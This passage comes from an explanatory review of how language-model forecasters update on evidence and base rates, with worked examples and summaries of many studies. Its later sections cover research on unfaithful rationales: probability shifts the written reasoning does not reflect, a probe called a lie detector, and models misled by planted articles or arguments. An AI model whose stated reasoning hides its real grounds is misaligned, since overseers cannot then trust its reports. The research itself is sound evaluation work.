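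Agarwal and colleagues counted a result as surprising if the model's belief reached or crossed 50%, so they did not need the exact size of the change. People with advanced degrees in science or technical subjects were surprised by 67% of the findings this method selected, compared with 11% of those selected by asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising. This supports comparing beliefs before and after evidence, but it does not show that the size of the change is accurate.

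In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested explicit updating on real forecasting questions. His Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a short record of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. The model chooses each new probability itself, without applying Bayes' rule, despite the system's name.

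Murphy compared this system with one that kept the search history but no such record, on 400 questions from ForecastBench. He scored both on the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. The record raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It lowered the score by 0.4 for GPT-5.4, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On market questions, the record also made the two Gemini models' forecasts vary much less between repeated runs. The gain may therefore come from steadier forecasts or better searches rather than from updates closer to the right size.

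He then replaced the model's own updates with a formula. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical if it were not. The formula turned the two ratings into an approximate likelihood ratio and added its logarithm to the running log-odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + α × ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

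This α scales the evidence, as β does in Grether's model. Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.4. Five such results would raise a forecast from 40% to 98% with α at 1, but only to 76% with α at 0.35.

| Method, on the same 80 questions and search results | Best α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast only | – | 63.1 |
| Formula, ratings of the full text alone | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Formula, ratings of summaries with earlier evidence in view | 0.35 | 65.7 |
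| Model's own updates | – | 70.4 |

The best version of the formula used the evidence at about a third of its rated strength, so at full strength it would have over-updated. Search results often repeat each other, and adding them up counts the same news several times, as with fuel prices and inflation. Scaling all the evidence down reduces this double counting but also weakens evidence that is new. Murphy chose the scaling factor, α, on the same 80 questions, which gives the formula an advantage, but it still did worse than the model's own updates. When he asked directly for the log likelihood ratio, the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

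The model's own updates could be erratic too. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 50% to 5% after its first search, then to 65% when it learned of the executive order that renamed the gulf. It stayed at 65% through seven more steps of inconclusive searching, then submitted 28% without a new search result. The website did not display the name, so the final step is from 28% to 0%. Including that step, the squared revisions add up to 0.78. For a forecaster that starts at 50% and updates correctly, this total averages 0.25, so it can reach 0.78 on at most 32% of questions. One such run is weak evidence, but a system that often behaved this way would be over-reacting.

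### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement could come from how strong the evidence was. Imagine a forecaster that reads the direction of every fact correctly but treats each one as if its likelihood ratio were 2 (or 1/2 for opposing facts). In the central-bank example, it would have these update ratios:

| Fact | True likelihood ratio | Expected shift | Actual shift | Update ratio |
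|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation barely below forecast | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.36 |
| Inflation below forecast | 3 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Inflation far below forecast | 5 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Bank announces a cut | 20 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

This forecaster would appear to over-update in an experiment that used weak facts and to under-update in one that used strong facts. Real models are not this crude, since Qwen3-8B moved further on stronger clinical evidence, but a milder version of the same tendency would produce the human pattern. It would also fit the over-reaction that Akke and colleagues found, because a handful of experiments is weak evidence about a space of up to 159,000 combinations.

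The amount of earlier evidence may independently affect how much models update. In the repeated games, a new action was just as informative in round 10 as in round 1, so weaker evidence cannot explain the falling slope. Perhaps the models respond to the *share* of A's so far, like the people who judged the coin. In a long record, a tenth A barely changes that share, even though it should shift the log-odds as much as the first. Sobotka and colleagues also found that actions from the middle rounds were harder to recover from Llama's internal activity than the first and last ones, which suggests that the model retained them less well.

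The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The study by He and colleagues measured drift without new evidence, so its models had nothing external to over-react to. That study and the one by Akke and colleagues inferred beliefs from written reasoning, while Sobotka and colleagues both asked the model and read its beliefs from inside the network. EvolveCast used stated forecasts, and its models appeared to update too little when judged against a crowd's movement, which is a rough standard. None of these methods measures how much a stated probability changes after one controlled edit to the evidence.

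An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the strength of an inflation report, the starting forecast, and the number of earlier reports in the prompt. Grether's model then gives a regression for the stated forecasts:

observed shift = (α − 1) × starting log-odds + β × expected shift

If the model gives every fact a middling weight, its update ratio should be above 1 for "barely below forecast" and below 1 for "far below forecast", even when the report is the only evidence. If the length of the record is responsible, the ratio for the same report should fall as more reports come before it, provided those earlier reports are independent of the new one.

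## What should happen when the base rate or reference class changes?

An experimenter can also keep the evidence fixed and change the forecast's starting point. In the central-bank example, the forecast is 40% before the inflation report. Suppose this figure comes from a sentence in the prompt: "The bank cut rates at 48 of its last 120 meetings." Those 120 meetings are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the March decision. The base rate is the 40% of them that ended in a cut. An earlier forecast in the prompt is not a base rate, because it is a judgment about this case rather than a count of other cases.

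An edit to this sentence can do four things. Each example below keeps the report of below-forecast inflation in the prompt, so the forecast starts at 67%.

| Edit | New sentence | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New number, same class | "The bank cut rates at 24 of its last 120 meetings" | Down, to 43% |
| Larger sample, same share | "Similar banks cut rates at 2 of 10 meetings" becomes "at 200 of 1,000 meetings" | Further down for the larger sample |
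| Different class | "Banks in neighbouring countries cut rates at 20% of their meetings" | Down, to somewhere between 43% and 67% |
| Narrower class that includes the cited fact | "The bank cut rates at 36 of the 54 meetings that followed a below-forecast inflation report" | None |

### A new number for the same class

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If that ratio stays the same, the forecast moves exactly as far as the base rate does, measured in log-odds:

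change in the forecast's log-odds = change in the base rate's log-odds

Lowering the base rate from 40% to 20% reduces its log-odds by 0.98, from −0.41 to −1.39. The forecast's log-odds therefore fall by the same amount, from 0.69 to −0.29, which is a probability of 43%. Counting meetings gives the same answer. A bank that cuts interest rates 20% of the time cuts them at 24 of 120 meetings. A low inflation report comes before 18 of those 24 meetings and before 24 of the 96 meetings without a cut. The bank therefore cuts rates at 18 of the 42 meetings that follow a low report, or 43%.

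In percentage points, the base rate falls by 20 and the forecast by 24, so the rule holds only in log-odds.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster starts from the stated rate alone. Suppose instead that it starts from the equal-weighted average, in log-odds, of this bank's rate and the rate at neighbouring banks, which also cut at 40% of their meetings. When this bank's rate falls to 20%, the average falls only half as far in log-odds, to 29%, and the inflation report then raises the forecast to 55%.

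| This bank's base rate | Forecast, full weight | Forecast, half weight | Forecast, no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 45% | 67% |
| 20% | 43% | 55% | 67% |
| 40% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 82% | 75% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% | 67% |

*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) defines classical base-rate neglect as a weight below 1 on how common the outcome is (α in Grether's model). Neglect could produce a forecast of 55%, but so could sensibly consulting a second class. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can state both banks' rates and lower both to 20%. The forecast should then fall to 43%, however the forecaster divides its weight between the classes. If it stops at 55% again, the forecaster either gives too little weight to base rates in general or relies on a third class that the prompt does not mention.

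The likelihood ratio may also change. A bank that cuts half as often may be more selective, so that 90% of its cuts follow low inflation instead of 75%. If 25% of its holds still follow low inflation, the ratio rises to 3.6 and the correct forecast is 47%. The experimenter can rule this out by stating in both versions how often low inflation came before a cut and before a hold, but this makes the test more like an arithmetic problem.

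### A larger or smaller sample

A rate of 20% means less when it comes from ten meetings than when it comes from a thousand. The beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, shows how much less. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the forecaster had already seen a cuts and b meetings without one. After a report of s cuts in n further meetings, the expected rate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

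Suppose the bank is new and has no record of its own. From general knowledge of central banks, the forecaster estimates a 40% chance of a rate cut at each meeting and gives that estimate the weight of about 20 observed meetings, so the prior is Beta(8, 12). The prompt then reports how often similar banks cut rates.

| Report about similar banks | Expected base rate | Forecast after the inflation report | Shift in log-odds |
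|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% | 0 |
| 2 cuts in 10 meetings | 33% | 60% | −0.29 |
| 20 in 100 | 23% | 48% | −0.78 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 20% | 43% | −0.96 |

The exact numbers depend on how much weight the general knowledge gets, which the experimenter has to guess or ask. If it counts as much as 2 meetings, the report of 2 in 10 should lower the forecast to 48%. If it counts as much as 200, the same report should lower it only to 66%. The order of the forecasts is a safer standard, because 200 in 1,000 should lower the forecast further than 2 in 10 whatever the weight of the prior, as long as its average is 40%. A forecaster that answers 43% to both has used the share and ignored the sample size, much as the people in Griffin and Tversky's coin problem did.

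To test whether a forecaster accounts for sample size, the reported share has to differ from what the forecaster already expects. A change from "4 of 10" to "400 of 1,000" should leave this forecast at 67%, so a forecaster that ignores sample size would pass. Large samples can also be less informative than they look. If most of the thousand meetings took place during one worldwide recession, they are far from a thousand independent cases.

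### A class that already includes the evidence

Narrowing the reference class can raise the base rate without any new evidence. The bank cut rates at 48 of 120 meetings, but at 36 of the 54 that followed a below-forecast inflation report, or 67%. A forecaster that starts from the narrower class has already taken the inflation report into account, so its forecast should be 67%. If it then adjusts for the below-forecast inflation, it counts the report twice, which raises the odds from 2:1 to 6:1 and the forecast from 67% to 86%.

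A forecaster can easily make this mistake when prompted to find a base rate and then adjust for the details of the case, because the best base rate may come from cases that share those details.

Partial overlap causes a smaller error. If the reference class is meetings that followed a fall in fuel prices, a forecaster that counts the inflation report in full reaches 82% instead of 67%, as in the earlier example.

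A reversal test would miss the double counting. Suppose the experimenter negates the inflation report, and the forecaster again starts from the 67% rate and applies the likelihood ratio, which is now one third. Its forecast falls from 86% to 40%. This shift of 2.20 in log-odds equals the expected shift, so the update ratio is 1 even though both forecasts are wrong. The correct forecasts are 67% before the negation and 18% after it. After the negation, the class of meetings with low inflation no longer fits the case, so the forecaster should switch to the other 66 meetings, 12 of which ended in a cut.

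Changing the reference class shows whether a forecaster counts the inflation report twice. The experimenter keeps the report and replaces "48 of its last 120 meetings" with "36 of the 54 meetings that followed a below-forecast inflation report". The stated rate rises by 27 points, but the forecast should not move, because the new rate already reflects the report. A forecaster that counts the report twice moves from 67% to 86%. One that moves very little has either accounted for the overlap or ignored both base rates, so a second test, which changes the rate within the same class, is needed to distinguish the two.

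### When the class itself is in dispute

The March decision belongs to many reference classes, including meetings of this bank, March meetings, meetings under the present governor and meetings at a time of slowing growth. The bank may have cut interest rates more often in some of these classes than in others. Hájek (2007) explains in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the probability of a single event can change with how people classify it, and that the event belongs equally to all of the classes.

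Philosophers usually raise the problem against frequentists, who define probability as the share of cases in which something happens. Hájek argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, once they specify how strongly someone *ought* to believe something. He concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. For example, the chance of a cut can have a definite value given only that this is one of the bank's meetings, but may have none if no class or evidence is specified.

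One traditional answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But several classes can qualify and give different base rates. Suppose the bank has cut interest rates at 60% of its March meetings and at 20% of its meetings under this governor, with at least a dozen meetings in each class. The narrower class that combines both, March meetings under this governor, may contain only one meeting, which is too few for reliable statistics.

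For this reason, an experimenter who replaces one class with another usually can't claim that a single new forecast is correct. If the prompt replaces this bank's 40% rate with a 20% rate from neighbouring countries, one reasonable forecaster might treat the neighbours as a close match and go to 43%. Another might think they have little in common with this bank and stay near 67%. The experimenter can still count a rise as an error, as well as a fall well below 43%, which would give the new class more than full weight. The forecaster should also give neighbouring countries about the same weight in two prompts that describe them the same way.

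An experimenter who wants an exact answer can specify how the case was chosen. For example, the experimenter can state in the prompt that one meeting was drawn at random from a list of 120, and give no other information about it except the inflation report. The list is then the right reference class by construction. However, this makes the question less like a real forecast, because future events aren't drawn at random from a list.

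### Base-rate neglect in people

The best-known experiment on base rates used a random draw of this kind. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave people short personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100. One group was told that the set contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. For the same sketch, the odds that the person was an engineer should differ between the groups by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. The average estimates were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. In log-odds, the base rate had roughly an eighth of the effect it should have had.

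People did use the base rate when they had no sketch to read. But when the sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's profession, they ignored the base rate and answered about 50% in both groups. An AI forecaster can be tested for the same mistake by adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt and checking whether the forecast still responds to a change in the base rate.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1980) examined when people use base rates and when they ignore them. In one problem, a taxi is involved in an accident at night in a city where one company runs 85% of the taxis and another runs 15%. A witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the taxi as belonging to the smaller company. Multiplying the prior odds of 15:85 by the likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%) gives a 41% probability that the taxi was the smaller company's, but the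 most common answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item dominate. They used the base rate more when it seemed to bear on the particular case, for instance because it was causally connected to the accident.

In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) disputed the conclusion that people routinely ignore base rates. He argued that the experiments show people almost always using them to some degree, and more so when they learn the rates from experience or see them as frequencies. He also objected to treating Bayes' rule as the standard of correctness, because few real problems fit it without extra assumptions, and researchers often didn't check whether their participants shared those assumptions. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date, so giving them less than full weight can be sensible.

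Koehler's objection applies equally to tests on language models. When a model's forecast moves half as far as the stated base rate, the cause may be base-rate neglect, or the model may have discounted the rate because the past 120 meetings might not be a good guide to the next one.

### Language models and a stated base rate

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured how far language models' judgments move when only a stated base rate changes. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds of "AI" by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

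Laubrock tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions. The base version had only learned to continue text, while the post-trained version had been trained further to be a useful assistant. He compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the German words for "AI" and "human" as its next word, rather than asking it for a percentage. The model therefore could not reason before answering.

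| Model | Base version, shift | Share of 2.77 | Post-trained version, shift | Share of 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.18 | 6% | 10.65 | 384% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.50 | 18% | 10.93 | 394% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 0.41 | 15% | 6.25 | 226% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.00 | 36% | 5.39 | 194% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.40 | 51% | 3.67 | 132% |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7 billion | 1.17 | 42% | 1.21 | 44% |

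All the base versions moved too little by this standard, and five of the six post-trained versions moved too much. The larger Gemma's shift of 10.93 multiplies the odds by about 56,000, when it should multiply them by 16. The results for the base versions resemble those of Imran and colleagues, whose text-continuation models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied.

Wording changed the size of the shift. When the sentence gave the share of human texts first, the smaller post-trained Gemma moved by 5.61 instead of 10.65, and the post-trained OLMo 2 by 4.37 instead of 5.39. The post-trained OLMo 3 Think moved slightly further, by 1.48. Each model stayed on the same side of the benchmark, so the rewording changed the size of the error but not its direction. Laubrock ran this check on only three of the six model families.

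Post-trained models may not give special weight to base rates. Their log-odds were more extreme in general and differed far more from one text to another. Laubrock therefore divided each shift by the typical spread among texts of the same kind. On this scale, the base versions moved by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained versions by 2.0 to 5.3, a much smaller difference than in the raw shifts. With the human share first, OLMo 2 moved about equally far before and after post-training. Some of the apparent over-use of base rates is therefore a general tendency towards extreme word probabilities, which might not appear when the same models state forecasts as percentages.

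Changing the base rate should shift the log-odds of every text by the same amount, and in the base versions it nearly did. In the post-trained versions, the standard deviation of the shift between texts was as high as 3.14, which is larger than the correct shift.

Laubrock calls 2.77 a reference point, not a norm, partly because a stated rate deserves less weight in a changing environment. The sentence described the study's own texts, so the reference class is less open to dispute than in most forecasts. Doubts about the class can justify giving the rate less than full weight, but not four times that weight, so a response several times too large is harder to defend than one that is too small.

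In 24 of 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same yes-or-no answer at both stated shares, so counting changed answers would have missed any effect of the stated share. Just adding a sentence that gave the share as 50% changed how readily the models answered "AI". An experimenter should therefore compare prompts that state two different base rates, rather than a prompt that states one with a prompt that doesn't.

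### Asking for a base rate first

Many guides to forecasting advise people to start from a base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether this advice helps language models. They gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using a plain control prompt and 37 variations. One variation, "Base Rate First", was an instruction to consider the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case. A related one, "Frequency-Based Reasoning", was an instruction to think about in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen.

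The changes in Brier score below are relative to the control prompt, and a negative number is an improvement. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. Unlike the simpler analysis, the main one allowed for differences between questions and models.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 (significant) |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 (significant) |
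| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 (significant) | +0.025 (significant) |

The two base-rate prompts may have helped slightly, but the gains were not significant in the main analysis. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two prompts in a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The gain in the main analysis was only 0.004, and combining "Base Rate First" with an instruction to reason step by step produced no gain. After correction for the number of prompts tested, neither combination was significantly better than the control in either analysis.

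Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse. The forecasts also became more extreme, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt. Double counting could produce this pattern, but the study didn't check the models' reasoning for it.

These results are weak evidence of how models respond to a change in the base rate, because the models had to supply the rate from memory. A forecast could be poor because the model recalled the wrong rate, chose an unhelpful reference class or adjusted badly from a good starting rate. A follow-up study could put a correct rate in the prompt and then change it. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may look for a base rate without prompting.

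### When a single example counts as bias

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes base-rate neglect in a benchmark of cognitive biases in language models. Each item has a control version and a version with an added trigger for the bias, and the model picks a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On average, the trigger lowered the answers by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These averages cover 30 kinds of bias, with no separate result for base-rate items, so they don't show whether the models neglect base rates.

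One sample item also shows how hard it is to say what counts as neglect. The model estimates the chance that a company's new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The trigger adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. Huang and colleagues count any change from the answer to the control version as an error.

But one similar successful launch does provide weak evidence. If the model's general knowledge suggests a success rate of 50% and carries as much weight as 20 past launches, one more success should raise the estimate to 52%. If forecasts must be multiples of 10%, the best answer is still 50%, and the scoring is fair. If the general knowledge carries only as much weight as four launches, the estimate should rise to 60%, and the scoring penalises a correct response. The competitor's success may also be less informative because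 people hear more about successful launches than about failures.

In the experiments on the models' internal states, an instruction meant to reduce judgment bias was no more precise. It told the models that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". That is sensible advice about one competitor's success, but a forecaster who applied it to the record of 120 meetings would ignore the base rate. A better test item would vary the number of examples, from one successful launch to 40 successes in 50, and check that the estimate barely moves for the single launch but moves a lot for the 50.

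## What does a correct response prove about the rationale and the forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives a rate cut a 67% chance and cites the below-forecast inflation report in its rationale. An experimenter negates the report, and the forecast falls to 18%, exactly as it should in the central-bank example. This is good evidence that the report moves the forecast. Whether the rationale correctly reports what moved the forecast, and whether the forecast is accurate, are separate claims. Each of the three can be true when the other two are false:

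| Forecaster | Does the inflation report move the forecast? | Does the rationale give the real cause? | Is the forecast accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops from 95% to 6% after the negation, but credits the governor's speech | Yes | No | No |
| Always answers 90%, and writes that it ignored the news because banks usually cut | No | Yes | No |
| Copies a market price of 67% from the prompt, but cites the inflation report | No | No | Yes |

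The market price is accurate because traders have already taken the inflation report into account, but it stays the same when the experimenter edits only the report. To catch the forecaster that attributes its forecast to the governor's speech, the experimenter also has to edit the speech and see that the forecast doesn't change.

Real models can also respond well to changed evidence but still forecast badly. The clinical model that Zeng and Zhang tested changed its predictions more when the evidence was stronger, yet it ranked real patients barely better than chance. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting agents on past events, therefore scores the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately.

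### Removing articles and comparing the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues looked for cases where evidence changes a forecast without showing up in the written reasoning. They used EF-8B, a forecasting model trained from Qwen3-8B. It reads several news articles, gives a short answer to a question (for example, where a court hearing will take place), and states the probability that its answer is correct.

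The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the full prompts. The average stated probability shifted by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of them. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the full prompt. Across all comparisons, the size of the shift and the amount of change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

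The 23% could be too high or too low. Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning by word overlap and the similarity of character sequences. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects either measure, so some of the 107 may have contained a visible change in conclusion. But reasoning that did not respond would still differ from the original by slightly more than the usual variation about half the time. If the researchers counted those cases as changed, the true share could be nearly twice as high.

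Comparing texts is also an indirect way to check a rationale after an article is removed. The model starts a new conversation that contains no sign of the missing article, so it cannot report the loss. It is more direct to check whether the *original* rationale cited the article whose removal moved the forecast.

As in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gives. If removing an article changes the answer from Dublin to Belfast but the model states a probability of 60% both times, the recorded shift is zero. An article may also have supplied the answer. EF-8B was right on 86–94% of questions when the correct answer appeared in the articles, and on 26–33% when it did not.

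### Are three answers enough for a 5-point threshold?

Each average in the experiment came from three answers. If single answers to the same prompt vary with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of three has a standard error of σ × √(2/3). With normally distributed noise, an article with no influence would then produce these false shifts:

| Standard deviation of single answers | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a shift above 5 points |
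|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.6 points | 0.2% |
| 4 points | 3.3 points | 13% |
| 6 points | 4.9 points | 31% |
| 8.5 points | 6.9 points | 47% |

Such shifts occurred in 35% of the experiment's comparisons. Variation with a standard deviation of 6.6 points would produce that many even if the articles had no influence.

That much variation is plausible. In Jhang's test on everyday scenes, two answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question differed by 9.6 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5. EF-8B's answers must vary less than that, or chance alone would have produced more shifts than the researchers found. But they could vary much less and still produce many shifts by chance. Sarfati and colleagues expect the shifts to be distinguishable from ordinary sampling variation, but the main text gives no result for this check.

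False shifts also affect the 107 cases. If removing an article had no effect and the probability moved by chance, unchanged reasoning is correct and leaves nothing out. All comparisons for a question use the same three answers to the full prompt, so an unusually high average of those answers can create several false shifts at once. The researchers resampled whole questions to calculate their margins of error, which accounts for the shared answers but does not remove the false shifts.

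With a standard deviation of 6 points, 12 answers per prompt would reduce the rate of false shifts to 4%. The researchers could also run the full prompts a second time, independently, and count how often the forecast shifts by more than 5 points between runs. Without either step, the experiment supports the claim that reasoning and probability often change by unrelated amounts, but it doesn't establish a precise rate of hidden influence.

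### Citing an article and depending on it

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added an article instead of removing one. Claude Sonnet wrote a misleading article for each of 489 questions, then judged whether EF-8B's reasoning cited the article and whether the reasoning accepted, weighed or rejected it.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the article's claim and cited it | 81.2% |
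| Mentioned the article but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted the claim without mentioning the article | 2.5% |
| Neither adopted nor mentioned it | 1.6% |

The model was easy to mislead but usually cited the article that misled it. The count slightly overstates how often it did so, because a question counted as "mentioned" if any of its three answers cited the article. On questions where the model adopted the claim, 3.8% of individual answers left the article out. This rate can't be compared with the 23% from the removals, because an added article gives the model something new to cite.

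A rationale may also cite evidence without treating it as a reason for the forecast. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt led one of 12 open-weight reasoning models to switch to the suggested answer. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" showed the reasoning acknowledging the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of language-model judges also checked the cases without a match. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer.

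The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, at 97.3% for the search with the panel and 53.9% for Claude. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Two forecasters' rationales are therefore comparable only if the experimenter judges both by the same rule. For the inflation report, a suitable rule is that the rationale must say the report raised or lowered the chance of a cut. Merely repeating the figure would not count.

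### What the model's internal activity adds

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, which they call a lie detector. It is a small statistical model that uses the activity inside EF-8B to estimate whether EF-8B's answer will be correct. They compared the probe's estimate with the stated probability before and after each change to the prompt. Across all 1,792 removals and additions, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57. In the 107 removals with unchanged reasoning, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

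That name is too strong. The probe and the stated probability both estimate whether the same answer is correct, so they should agree more closely with each other than with a count of shared words. Chance can also move both together, because if one answer happens to be more confident than usual, a probe that reads the activity behind that answer will probably register the extra confidence too. The researchers could rule out this effect by using one set of answers for the probe and another for the stated probability.

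They compared the cases with unchanged reasoning to others in which the stated probability had shifted by almost the same amount. The probe's estimate moved by 6.5 points in the first group and 8.8 in the second. They conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but the same gap would appear if more of the shifts in the first group were noise in the stated number.

The forced answers described earlier are evidence about when the larger EF-32B settles its forecast. They matched its usual answers 67% of the time on the main test set, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets of questions from another news source. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the main set by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

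A rationale written after the decision can still be true. EF-32B could use the inflation report while processing the prompt, arrive at 67%, and then correctly name the report as its reason. The forced answers are evidence that the written steps often have little effect on the forecast, which is a different fault from naming the wrong evidence.

### Planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested the written steps directly by planting a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. The study used 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law, and tested 12 open models. It counted only cases in which the planted argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached on its own.

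A model had to meet three conditions to pass. Its original reasoning had to match its answer. Its new reasoning and answer had to follow coherently from the planted argument, or the model had to explain why they didn't. Its conclusion or answer also had to change. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 28%. Pass rates averaged 24% for code and 70% for legal questions.

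Most failures were breaks in coherence after the planted argument. In the central-bank example, the planted text might claim that inflation was above forecast and that the bank will therefore hold. A model that then puts the chance of a cut at 67% without comment has gone back to the report in the prompt, and a reader can't tell why. But a model that points out the mistake and keeps its 67%, which is the best possible response for a forecaster, would also fail under the formula, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% therefore includes some sound behaviour and is not a rate of misleading rationales.

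Han and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models are more faithful. After they adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. The two may still be weakly linked, but a model's accuracy is no substitute for testing its reasoning. None of the problems involved forecasting, so the result may not carry over exactly.

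### Testing the measures themselves

All these experiments assume that their measures can distinguish a model's real reason from a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested this by creating cases where the reason was known. They gave one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

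Seven measures were tested on four tasks with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and none did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one beat chance in five of eight tests. It paraphrases the start of the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored the right explanation higher on fact-checking questions 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma.

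The models' true reasons were not always known for certain. On one task, which used analogies between cities and countries, a check that the models had absorbed the false facts succeeded less than half the time. The scoring also put yes-or-no measures at a disadvantage, because giving both explanations the same score counted as a failure. One such measure, which inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes, scored zero on every task, probably because it could not distinguish between the explanations rather than because it scored the wrong ones higher.

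Recording how much the model's prediction changed, instead of a yes-or-no result, helped a great deal. With Qwen on fact-checking, the success rate of a measure that cuts the reasoning short rose from 3% to 75%. This is another reason to avoid flip rates in forecast tests.

A measure can also show a clear difference between two models but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports such a case for Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The measure was how much a model's answer changed without its written reasoning, and the change was smaller for the model that an outside criterion had identified as more faithful. A significant difference between two forecasters therefore does not show whose rationales are more truthful.

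### When the probability does not fit the analysis

A forecaster can describe the evidence correctly and still give a probability that does not follow from it. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. They come from an audit by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, in which experts reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts.

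In one case, the agent estimated the chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The primary had drawn 1.1 million, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. The agent wrote out this calculation but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and answered 25%. The election drew more than 2 million ballots.

Schwarz interprets this as the agent backing away from a conclusion it had correctly worked out. The calculation supports a weaker version of that criticism, because 1.34 million is only just above the threshold. If such estimates have a standard deviation of 200,000 ballots, the chance of passing 1.3 million is 58%. An unstable ratio makes the estimate less certain, which is a reason to move towards 50% but not down to 25%. To justify 25%, the agent would need a central estimate below 1.17 million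 and a reason for it.

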